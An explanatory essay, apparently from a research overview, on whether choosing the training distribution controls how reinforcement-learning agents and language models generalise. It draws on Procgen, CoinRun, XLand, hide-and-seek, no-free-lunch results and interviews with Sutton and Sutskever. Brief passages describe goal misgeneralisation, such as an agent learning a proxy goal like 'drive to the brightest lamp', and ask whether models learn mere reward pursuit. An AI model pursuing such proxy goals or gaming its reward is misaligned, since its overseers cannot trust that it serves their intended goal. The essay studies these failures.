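# Can generalisation in machine learning be controlled by choosing the training distribution?

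## What it would mean to control generalisation through training data

Generalisation, in machine learning, is what a trained system does in situations it did not meet during training. Everyone who builds a system relies on generalisation to some degree, because nobody can train it on every situation it will later face. One proposal for controlling generalisation is to choose the training distribution, which is the set of situations the system practises on, such as games, tasks or simulated worlds, and how often it meets each. The designer hopes that this choice also determines what the system does elsewhere.

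Much of the research on this proposal comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The system acts in an environment, such as a simulated world, a game or a task. At each step it observes something about the environment's state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. Most of the environments relevant here have many levels, which are concrete instances of the environment, such as a single maze layout. Language models are now trained by the same process. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, a grader (usually a program, or another model with a marking scheme) scores its attempts,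 and training uses the scores to reinforce whatever worked.

### New levels and new kinds of level

Researchers in reinforcement learning long tested their policies on the same levels they had trained them on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likened this to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers. The practice hides overfitting, because a policy can score well in a maze either by learning to find its way or by memorising that maze. Only testing the policy in a maze it has never seen can distinguish the two.

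Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the problem in a way that covers most of the experiments. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training on the test levels. They call whatever determines a level its context. This can be a random seed that a level generator turns into a layout, or a list of settings such as object colour and gravity strength. The context stays fixed throughout each attempt at the level. An environment is then a set of contexts, each with a probability, and an experimenter picks two subsets of it, one for training and one for testing. The aim is a policy with the highest expected reward on the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full range of seeds.

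Kirk and colleagues also define a variant in which the training procedure may change how often each context appears during training, but may only use contexts from the training set. Most attempts to choose situations cleverly fall under this variant.

The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap, which is performance on training situations minus performance on new ones:

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

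Here π is the policy and R its expected reward. If a policy finishes 90% of its training levels and 60% of new ones, the gap is 30 points. Kirk and colleagues point out an obvious flaw in this measure, which is that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap can also be zero because the test levels happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score.

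The difficulty of the test depends on where the new levels come from. In Procgen, the training seeds are a random sample of the same range that supplies the test, so the new levels are unseen but come from the same distribution. Situations that the training distribution never or almost never produces are out of distribution. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots with properties, such as mass, that changed between training and testing, and found existing methods especially weak in out-of-distribution situations. They also argue that any system that leaves the simulator will inevitably face such situations, because no one can predict and model all the conditions of the real world.

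A driving simulator with two settings can illustrate the distinctions that Kirk and colleagues draw among test situations (their own example uses friction and gravity). Friction runs from 0 (perfectly slick) to 1 (dry), and light runs from 0 (pitch dark) to 1 (full daylight). Some training levels vary friction between 0.5 and 1 in full daylight, and the others vary light between 0.5 and 1 on a dry road. A test at friction 0.7 in full daylight is interpolation, because it falls inside the range that training covered. A test at friction 0.5 and light 0.5 is what the survey calls combinatorial interpolation, because training included each value but never both together. A test at friction 0.2 is extrapolation.

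Dusk on a wet road is out of distribution in this simulator, even though the policy has seen dusk and wet roads separately. Nothing in its training showed that the two settings can vary independently. Kirk and colleagues expect every kind of generalisation to be harder when the training levels are this narrow, and they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate at all. Extrapolation needs help from something else, such as prior knowledge from related environments, assumptions about how levels vary, or a strong inductive bias, meaning whatever in the learner, apart from the data, makes it prefer one solution among those that fit the data.

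Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible, though they do not prove it, to guarantee anything about generalisation to new contexts from the split into training and test alone. One can always construct an environment in which the test levels obey rules that cannot be inferred from the training levels. This limits what choosing the training data could achieve by itself. They add that a change which improves generalisation in some settings may damage it in others. A claim to have "improved generalisation" therefore means little unless it specifies the settings.

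The same distinctions apply to language models that act as agents, taking many steps in a website or a text-based world. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in a simulated web shop, and its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. They also trained the model on each of five environments separately. Its score rose by 15 to 65 points in the training environment, while its average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The effect of training on one kind of task on performance at another is called transfer, and it can be negative. For example, training on BabyAI, a small grid world, cut the model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise reports large gains in the training environment and frequent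 losses in others.

### Situations, reward and learner

Discussions of "training data" often conflate three things that a designer can change separately, namely the situations, the reward and the learner. In the driving simulator, the situations are the levels, including which roads appear, how slippery and dark they are, and how often each condition occurs. The reward is what earns points in those levels, such as a quick arrival or a smooth ride. The learner is the network, including its design, size and any prior knowledge, together with the procedure that updates it. The claim examined here is about the situations, so the question is how much behaviour outside the training levels changes when only those levels change and the reward and learner stay the same.

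Generalisation depends partly on the learner. In CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built to measure overfitting, two agents trained on the same levels for the same reward but used different image-processing networks. One design generalised much better at every size of training set. Someone who saw only the better agent's results might have attributed its generalisation to the training levels.

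*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a blog post by James Betker of OpenAI, takes the opposite view in close to its strongest form. After watching many training runs, Betker concluded that a model's behaviour does not depend on its architecture or optimiser: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." His evidence is that quite different image generators, given enough capacity and training time on the same dataset, end up producing the same images. This is striking, but it concerns how well models reproduce things similar to their training data, and leaves open what they do far from that data. A dataset of images or text also contains answers as well as situations, so one could accept everything in the post and still doubt that the choice of situations determines how a model generalises.

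The opposite error is to credit the learner for an effect of the data, as a recent case illustrates. Language models can learn from worked solutions by imitating them (supervised fine-tuning), or can attempt the problems themselves and get a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning). According to a popular slogan, reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that the comparisons behind the slogan gave the two methods different amounts of data. In their own experiments, both methods used the same collection of mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning ordinarily used a single correct solution.

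With that imbalance in place, reinforcement learning generalised better than fine-tuning, raising the model's average on reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. When Hou and colleagues gave fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, most of the difference disappeared. When they matched the total number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, the two methods generalised about equally well, and a suitable mixture of sources put fine-tuning ahead. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported a similar result on a set of decision-making tasks, where the apparent memorising came largely from instructions that never varied in wording, and more varied instructions removed much of the problem.

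These results count in favour of data over training method, but they don't quite isolate the effect of the training situations. Hou and colleagues drew on the same pool of problems throughout and mainly changed the number and variety of the solutions. The best mixture also took nine tenths of its solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the method that fine-tuning overtook.

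In reinforcement learning, the designer only partly controls the training distribution, because the designer chooses the levels but the policy's actions determine which parts of them it encounters. If a simulated car always brakes early enough to avoid skidding, its training data will contain no skids, however many icy roads the designer provides.

### Three strengths of control

"Control" could mean several things here, and evidence for a weak kind can easily pass for evidence of a strong one.

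The most modest kind of control is raising performance in new situations. The designer chooses the training levels so that the car crashes less often on roads that were not in its training. A higher test score is enough to show success, even if the designer doesn't know which roads the car will still crash on.

To predict behaviour, the designer must be able to say in advance, from what went into training, what the policy will do in a given new situation. This includes predicting failure, since someone who knows that a self-driving car cannot handle ice can keep it off the ice. The algorithm that performs best is not always the most predictable. Kirk and colleagues describe a case where one might prefer the algorithm with the lower test score, because the smaller gap between its training and test scores gives better assurance that it will do about as well in use as it did in training. Zhao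 and colleagues found that choosing among algorithms by their training performance led to the wrong choice for generalisation.

Steering is the most demanding. It means getting the intended policy out of the many that can earn full marks in training but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the car's destination is under the brightest street lamp in every training level. "Drive to the destination" and "drive to the brightest lamp" then produce the same behaviour and reward, and more levels of that sort would not favour either. The lamp is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that fits most of training as well as the intended one does. If the car drove skilfully to the brightest lamp instead of the destination in a new town, that would be goal misgeneralisation. Its driving skill would have generalised, so a designer who had only tried to raise performance might notice nothing wrong until the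 brightest lamp was no longer at the destination.

### Why games, and how games supply their own training

Much of the evidence comes from games, mostly for practical reasons. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) notes that the rules of a game limit its scope and define the possible actions and the end exactly, and that nobody disputes who won. Experiments are also quick. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because its generations are short. The comparison implies a hope that what researchers learn from the game holds beyond it. Plaat also cautions that people who watch a machine excel at something that takes a clever human tend to assume it will do well elsewhere, because a human would.

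Another advantage of games with two or more players is that they allow self-play, in which the learner trains against or alongside itself or a copy of itself, often an earlier version. The other player is part of the situation the learner faces, so the training distribution shifts as the learner improves, and nobody has to design harder levels. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with producing strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games, but warn that it can also converge on inferior ones.

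A curriculum is any training distribution that changes as the learner improves, whether a person or a program controls the changes. The simplest alternative is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed, wide distribution. Xi and colleagues tried a simple curriculum in BabyAI, and their larger model scored 90.2 when trained on easy tasks before hard ones, 88.8 when trained on a mixture, and 86.5 when trained on hard tasks first.

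### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about what makes a training distribution good, and about whether it matters much. Some think varied experience produces broad generalisation, so designers should make training as varied as possible. Others think the learner matters more than its experiences, and that different networks trained on the same levels will behave differently. Still others think designers should choose situations based on where the learner fails. They often measure failure by regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the learner's score.

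Views differ on five points. The first is whether the skills an agent builds through self-play in games carry over to other tasks. The second is whether self-play prepares it for opponents and partners it has not met. The third is whether the choice of training situations decides which goal a system learns. The fourth is whether varied training scenarios teach language models good conduct or merely the pursuit of reward. The fifth, which underlies the others, is whether designers can include the situations that matter most in training at all.

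## The view that wider experience produces wider generalisation

Researchers who put variety first think it makes a general policy the easiest one for a learner to adopt. A learner that meets only a few situations can memorise what to do in each, or rely on a shortcut that happens to work in all of them. As the situations multiply, memorising becomes harder and shortcuts start to fail. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of more than 2,000 papers on training environments, call the environment "the decisive factor that determines the robustness, safety, and generalizability" of intelligent systems. The survey mainly charts which environments researchers have used, so support for such a strong claim has to come from experiments that change the variety of training and keep everything else the same.

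### How variety could favour a general policy

Suppose each level of a game is a room with four coloured doors, one of which is the exit. The agent carries a key marked with a symbol, and the exit has the same symbol. In nine out of ten rooms, the exit also happens to be green.

If training has only ten rooms, the agent can memorise the answer for each room, or it can always take the green door and memorise the one exception. Either is probably easier to learn than comparing symbols, and either gets every training room right. If training has 10,000 rooms, the agent would need to memorise 10,000 answers, or 1,000 exceptions to the green-door habit, while the rule of matching the symbols is as simple as it was with ten rooms.

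Adding rooms also changes what the agent learns from each attempt. Suppose it gets 10,000 attempts in total. With ten rooms, it returns to each about 1,000 times, so a memorised answer keeps earning reward. With 10,000 rooms, it sees each about once, so a memorised answer is hardly ever useful again. Getting better at matching symbols helps in every room, so almost every attempt reinforces it.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the extra rooms have to include some where the shortcut fails. If the green door were right in all 10,000 rooms, it would be like the street lamp that marked the destination in every training level. Second, matching symbols has to be easy for this particular learner, and that depends on its inductive bias. A network that could barely compare two symbols might go on memorising for much longer.

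### How many levels it takes

OpenAI measured this in 2019 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth trained on a newly generated level at every attempt, about two million in all. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even the agent with 16,000 did noticeably better on its training levels than on new ones. The ninth agent had the best test score. Since all nine trained for the same number of steps, the difference came from the variety of levels.

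The same experiments suggest that an agent's experience can widen without adding training levels. While training on a fixed set of 500 levels, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried. This may be because random actions push the agent into parts of a level that its own policy would have avoided. But random actions also make a memorised sequence of moves unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

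*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose as the training set grew past a certain size. This is surprising because in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score, since there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Procgen levels vary a lot in difficulty, and an agent learns little from a hard level if it never reaches the reward. A large set also contains many easier levels, where the agent can learn reusable skills, such as timing a jump, that get it further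 in the hard ones. Memorising a route through an easy level would not help it do this. If this explanation is right, the higher training scores are a sign of generalisation from some training levels to others. It fits the results well, but Cobbe and colleagues did not test it separately.

Cobbe and colleagues tested what happens when variety is missing. In one variant, every attempt began at the same first level, and the agent reached each new level only by finishing the previous one. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

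These are clean results about a narrow kind of generalisation, to new levels of the one game that each agent had played.

### Varying the game itself

DeepMind's XLand project varied the game as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D playground in which a task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. The world has floors, ramps and movable objects. A goal combines simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by seeing an opponent while near the yellow sphere. The player earns one point for every step at which its goal is met, up to 900.

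A map of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10^16 landscapes, and the available relations allow more than 10^37 two-player games. Each agent receives its own goal as part of its input, so playing a new game means following a new instruction made of familiar parts. Much of this generalisation is what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on 11,746 tasks that they had kept out of training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible, for instance because they required making an opponent pick something up. This is a weak test, since a single point counts as some reward. The researchers also wrote a separate set of 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, which were harder to pass by luck. The agent averaged 585 points across this set.

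This breadth depended on how the researchers selected tasks as well as on how varied the tasks were. Most tasks drawn from a fixed distribution were too easy or too hard to teach the agents anything, so the researchers filtered tasks throughout training. They kept a task only if the agent did not already score highly on it, the agent could reliably beat a player that moved at random, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the filter let through harder tasks. Removing the filter cut performance by about 65%, measured at the weakest tenth of tasks. Early in training, agents with neither the filter nor a separate aid to exploration learned nothing useful.

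So both conditions offered a huge range of situations, but only the changing selection made good use of it. Someone who thinks variety is what matters can accept this result, since the selection still draws on the same wide space, but would have to add that the choice of situations matters too. The result also gives a reason to study how to choose levels automatically, which is a separate research programme.

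Some of the hand-written tasks put the agent in situations its training could not have produced. Every training world had ramps to its upper floors. In one test world without a ramp, the agent threw objects until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. The agent did badly on other tests. No training world contained a pit that a player could not climb out of, and when the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and could not get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to assume they could not get trapped. That was a sensible assumption to learn from those worlds, and more worlds of the same kind would only have reinforced it.

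Wide training also made later learning faster. On selected hand-written tasks, half an hour of further training raised the agent's score from 39% of the maximum to 77%. An agent trained from scratch for the same half-hour reached 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks.

### Variety that the agents create

In a slightly earlier project at OpenAI, much of the variety came from the agents' opponents. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) used self-play to train two teams of agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the objects.

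At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to put a ramp against the shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building anything.

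Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and move the box across the floor to the shelter while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking every box before the game began.

Each new strategy put the other team in new situations, but the agents still needed the designers to vary the environment. When Baker and colleagues randomised the playing area less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and sometimes the hiders settled for carrying a box around as a shield.

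To find out whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything beyond the game, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with two other groups: agents with no earlier training, and agents whose earlier training had rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

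The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters reached the same final score as agents that had never built one, but took slightly longer to do so. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the hide-and-seek agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too entangled with the original game to carry over. The agents' impressive sequence of strategies in the game was a poor predictor of transfer, even though the tests used the same objects, controls and senses. Self-play in games has since been used to train language models, where the games differ more from the tasks the models are meant to improve on.

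### Evidence from outside reinforcement learning

It is easier to vary the range of situations and nothing else in supervised learning, where the learner's actions don't affect the data it receives. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next answer in a series of numerical examples that all followed one hidden linear rule. They drew the rule for each series from a fixed list of M rules, and varied M while keeping the total number of training sequences the same, so a longer list meant more variety but no more data.

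For a list of known rules w₁, …, w_M, the best possible prediction on the training distribution is a weighted average of what each rule on the list would predict for a new input x:

prediction = p₁(w₁·x) + p₂(w₂·x) + … + p_M(w_M·x)

The better rule i fits the examples so far, the larger its weight pᵢ. In effect, this method looks up the hidden rule on the list. It works well in training but fails on a rule that isn't on the list. The general method would work out the rule from the examples, without a list.

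With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved much like the look-up method and could not solve new tasks, but with enough rules it could. In a smaller transformer, the change came at around 2,900 rules, above which learning progressed much as it did with an unlimited supply of rules. Training for four times as long gave similar results, so the look-up behaviour wasn't simply a result of when training stopped.

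This result supports the view very clearly, but it also implies that the generalisation depended on something about the learner as well as on the variety of its training data. Even with several thousand rules on the list, looking them up remains the optimal policy for the training distribution. The transformer generalised because it fell short of that optimum and found the general method instead. A learner that always found the best fit to its training data would have kept looking up rules at any M.

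Image recognition provides larger-scale evidence. Across common image classifiers, accuracy on unusual test images rises roughly linearly with accuracy on standard ones. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from pairs of images and captions, does much better on the unusual images than expected from this trend. It differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so it was unclear which differences caused the improvement.

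*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences separately. It ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and CLIP's training objective as the main explanation. Switching the source of the images from the standard ImageNet collection to the YFCC collection changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the choice of training distribution largely determines robustness, and that other factors play "a small or non-existent role".

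That conclusion is about which images a model trains on, and doesn't by itself show that the better collection worked because it was more diverse. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Together, the two results are strong evidence that training data affects robustness, but weaker evidence that the diversity of the data is responsible.

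### Hundreds of environments for language models

By 2026 researchers were applying this idea in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. They write or generate hundreds of small environments with automatic scoring and train a model on all of them. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images. Their 520 environments are programs that each generate an endless supply of one kind of problem. One program picks two angles of a triangle, calculates the third, and draws the triangle with that angle missing for the model to find. The scoring is exact because the program calculates the answer before drawing the picture. Each environment has ten levels of difficulty, and the model moves up as its accuracy improves.

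Yang and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on ten benchmarks made by other researchers. The models' average scores rose from 52.6 to 55.2, 40.9 to 43.4, and 63.4 to 66.5. These gains are modest, but they are more informative than a similar rise in Procgen would be, because the training generator did not produce the tests.

They also trained separate copies of the first model on each of the five groups of environments:

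| Training environments | Number | Average score | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.61 | – |
| Patterns and logic | 104 | 52.76 | 0.15 |
| Spatial | 111 | 53.84 | 1.23 |
| Counting | 30 | 53.98 | 1.37 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 54.44 | 1.83 |
| Diagrams | 144 | 54.59 | 1.98 |
| All five groups | 520 | 55.23 | 2.62 |

Training on all the environments gave the best average, as the view predicts. But the diagram environments alone produced three quarters of that gain, and 30 counting environments helped more than 104 environments of patterns and logic, so the number of environments is evidently a rough measure of useful variety.

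Yang and colleagues argue that transfer depends more on the capability a task requires than on its visual format. The model trained on the group whose format matched a benchmark was the best specialist on only one benchmark in ten. On MathVerse, a test of problems with geometric figures, the mathematics specialist scored below the untrained model, while the diagram specialist did best. Many MathVerse questions leave out the written description, so reading the figure is the main difficulty, and training on diagrams had given more direct practice at that.

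In another case, mathematics training raised the score on a set of maze puzzles by 20 points, while spatial training raised it by only 16.7, even though the spatial training included finding paths. Yang and colleagues attribute this to practice in multi-step reasoning. However, the scores are consistent with a test of 30 mazes, so the two specialists may differ by a single maze. Some of the paper's other evidence is equally weak. For example, Yang and colleagues contrast the mathematics and diagram specialists on a benchmark of scientific charts, where the scores were 42.0 and 41.9.

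The general claim is plausible, and it would explain why training on one environment at a time, as Xi and colleagues did, helped so unevenly in other environments. However, Yang and colleagues mostly identified the shared capability after seeing where the scores had risen.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools in increasing numbers of environments. A language model built the 1,978 environments from real data it found on the web, giving each a database and tools for reading and changing it. The average score across four kinds of test task rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It rose most steeply between 10 and 500 environments, after which adding more helped less.

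Web search, which rose from 7% to 47%, accounts for about half of the doubling. Two of the starting scores are the same as those of the original model before any of this training. In the full training recipe, the model first imitates 40,000 worked examples from another model, so part of the rise may come from imitation and not from the environments.

The average also omits some areas where performance improved little. It includes only the part of the MCP-Mark benchmark that tests work with the Postgres database system. After training on nearly 2,000 environments, the larger of the two models scored 38.1% on that part, but only about 4% on each of the parts that involve GitHub, the note-taking service Notion and control of a web browser. Its GitHub score was no better than before training.

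*RLVE* (2025) offers evidence that these gains depend on the training environments as well as the amount of training. The experiment started with a small language model that had already been through long reinforcement learning. Further training on 400 new environments raised the model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continued training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power.

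The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so variety was not the only difference between the two runs. In a separate experiment that varied the number of environments, larger collections consistently improved performance on environments outside the collection. It seems that a model can reach a point where it has learned all it can from a fixed set of problems, and that new kinds of problem then help more than further practice on the old ones.

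### How far the gains reach

The evidence is strongest where the test resembles the training. In Procgen, the gap could close completely because the training and test levels came from the same generator. XLand's new games combined familiar relations and objects. In the hide-and-seek tests, changing only the task was enough to make the benefit small. TRON's outside benchmarks differ more from its training, and the gains on them were 2.5 to 3.1 points. Wider training therefore improves performance in new situations, but mostly in those from the same family as the training situations or a closely related one.

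This view has been less useful for predicting behaviour. Researchers found the thresholds in these experiments, such as 10,000 levels or 2,900 rules, by trying many sizes, and the thresholds depend on the network and the game. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* begins to address prediction by ranking training environments according to how well models trained in each one performed in the others. Two properties related to planning helped explain the ranking, but it covers only a handful of environments. Yang and colleagues recommend variety partly because they think nobody can reliably predict which capability a future task will need, so it is safest to train as many as possible.

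These experiments provide little evidence about steering generalisation, because they measure whether an agent succeeds at the task and not which goal it pursues. OpenAI's ninth CoinRun agent played about two million different levels, but the coin was at the far right in every level, so the agent could have succeeded by learning either to reach the coin or to move right.

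## The view that the learner matters more than its experiences

Something other than its training levels must have determined whether the CoinRun agent learned to reach the coin or to move right. Researchers who think the learner matters more than its experiences consider this normal. In their view, many policies fit any training set equally well, and what a system does in new situations depends on which of these policies its network, learning procedure and starting point make easiest to learn.

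### Why data cannot choose between rules that fit it

Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are eight settings. A rule has to give "on" or "off" for every setting, which makes 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner sees six of the settings. The lamp is off in all four with switch 1 down, and on in both settings with switches 1 and 2 up. The learner has never seen switch 1 up with switch 2 down. Four rules fit everything it has seen:

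| The lamp is on when switch 1 is up and... | Unseen setting with switch 3 up | Unseen setting with switch 3 down |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing else is needed) | on | on |
| switch 2 or switch 3 is up | on | off |
| switch 2 is up or switch 3 is down | off | on |
| switch 2 is up | off | off |

If the learner guesses "on" for both unseen settings, it gets two right under the top rule, one under each of the middle rules and none under the bottom rule. The average is one right out of two, and every other pair of guesses has the same average. Seeing a seventh setting would leave two possible rules, and the learner would still have an even chance of guessing the eighth correctly.

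A designer who can show only six settings can choose which four rules fit the examples, but there will always be four. To narrow them down, the learner has to favour some rules over others, for instance by preferring the top one because it involves only one switch. That preference is an inductive bias that the six examples do not support.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this, one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If every possible rule linking inputs to outputs counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen. This holds even for an algorithm that tests several models on held-out data and keeps the worst.

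Wolpert's theorem shows that data can't produce generalisation without some help from the learner. It doesn't show that all learners do equally well in practice, or that the choice of data is unimportant. Almost all the rules in Wolpert's average are patternless, so the answer for one input has no bearing on the answer for any other. Real images, games and sentences do have patterns, and a mild preference for simple rules may work well across a great many real problems.

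In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied whether real systems face such ties. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, the network's initial weights. The models scored almost the same on new examples from the training distribution, but differed much more on "stress tests", such as blurred or pixelated photographs, or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

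D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. Their models shared the same data and network design and differed only in their random seeds, so the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to control generalisation through either data or design. It doesn't show that seeds matter more than data in general, since a training set that included scans from the extra camera would presumably have made the models' scores on that test more similar.

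### Sutton on what gradient descent does

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks better generalisation requires a better algorithm. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025), he argued that nothing in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, favours solutions that generalise well. Gradient descent repeatedly makes slight adjustments to a network's weights in whichever direction most reduces its errors on the training data. It therefore finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but when several solutions exist, the one it finds may generalise well or badly.

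Networks do sometimes generalise well. Sutton's explanation is that "the researchers did it", by trying one network design or representation after another and keeping whatever transfers. He says the field has very few automatic techniques for promoting transfer, and that modern deep learning uses none of them.

Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving Olympiad mathematics, which looks like generalisation. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had already seen, so their successes are poor evidence. He added that if only one solution gets all the training problems right, a model that finds it hasn't generalised in his sense, which requires a choice between good and bad solutions.

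Gradient descent can favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts, so it ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

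But the preference may be wrong for the problem, and it also depends on where training starts. From w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the same procedure ends at 1.5 and 0.5. Given a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5, although both were trained in the same way on the same data. This leaves a weaker version of Sutton's claim, that gradient descent favours some solutions over others but nothing guarantees that those solutions are good.

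Sutton would find it harder to explain away the transformer that learned a general method for linear problems, even though looking up known rules would have scored better in training. He could reply that researchers settled on transformers because they tend to generalise in this way. That may be true, but it makes his claim difficult to test, because any network that generalises well can count as one that researchers selected.

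### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion by comparing models with people. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' scores on difficult tests, and suspected that companies add to the problem by basing their training environments on those tests.

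Sutskever drew an analogy with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every proof technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more.

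Patel identified two ways developers could respond if skill in coding competitions doesn't bring good judgement about real software. They could add environments that train that judgement too, as someone who puts variety first would. Or they could ask why the skill didn't carry over and look for a method that learns more from each environment. Sutskever leans towards this second response.

The analogy leaves out what the student with 100 hours of practice had been doing beforehand, and Patel asked about this. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", some quality that practice doesn't supply. One could equally suppose that they had spent the other 9,900 hours on a wide range of things, in which case the analogy would support variety in training.

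Sutskever's better argument is that people learn well from little experience, even when its range is narrow. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever recalled that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had seen little besides the inside of the family home. Evolution might explain such good vision, since our ancestors needed it for millions of years. It can hardly explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well, because those skills are too recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than machines do, and that machines could have one too.

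That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the better method. Sutskever said he had opinions about what that method is, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

### The same training from different starting models

Researchers can study the question more directly by giving different learners the same training. With language models, the starting model is the easiest thing to change. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text. Before reinforcement learning, many add a stage called mid-training, which uses the same method on a narrower selection of data.

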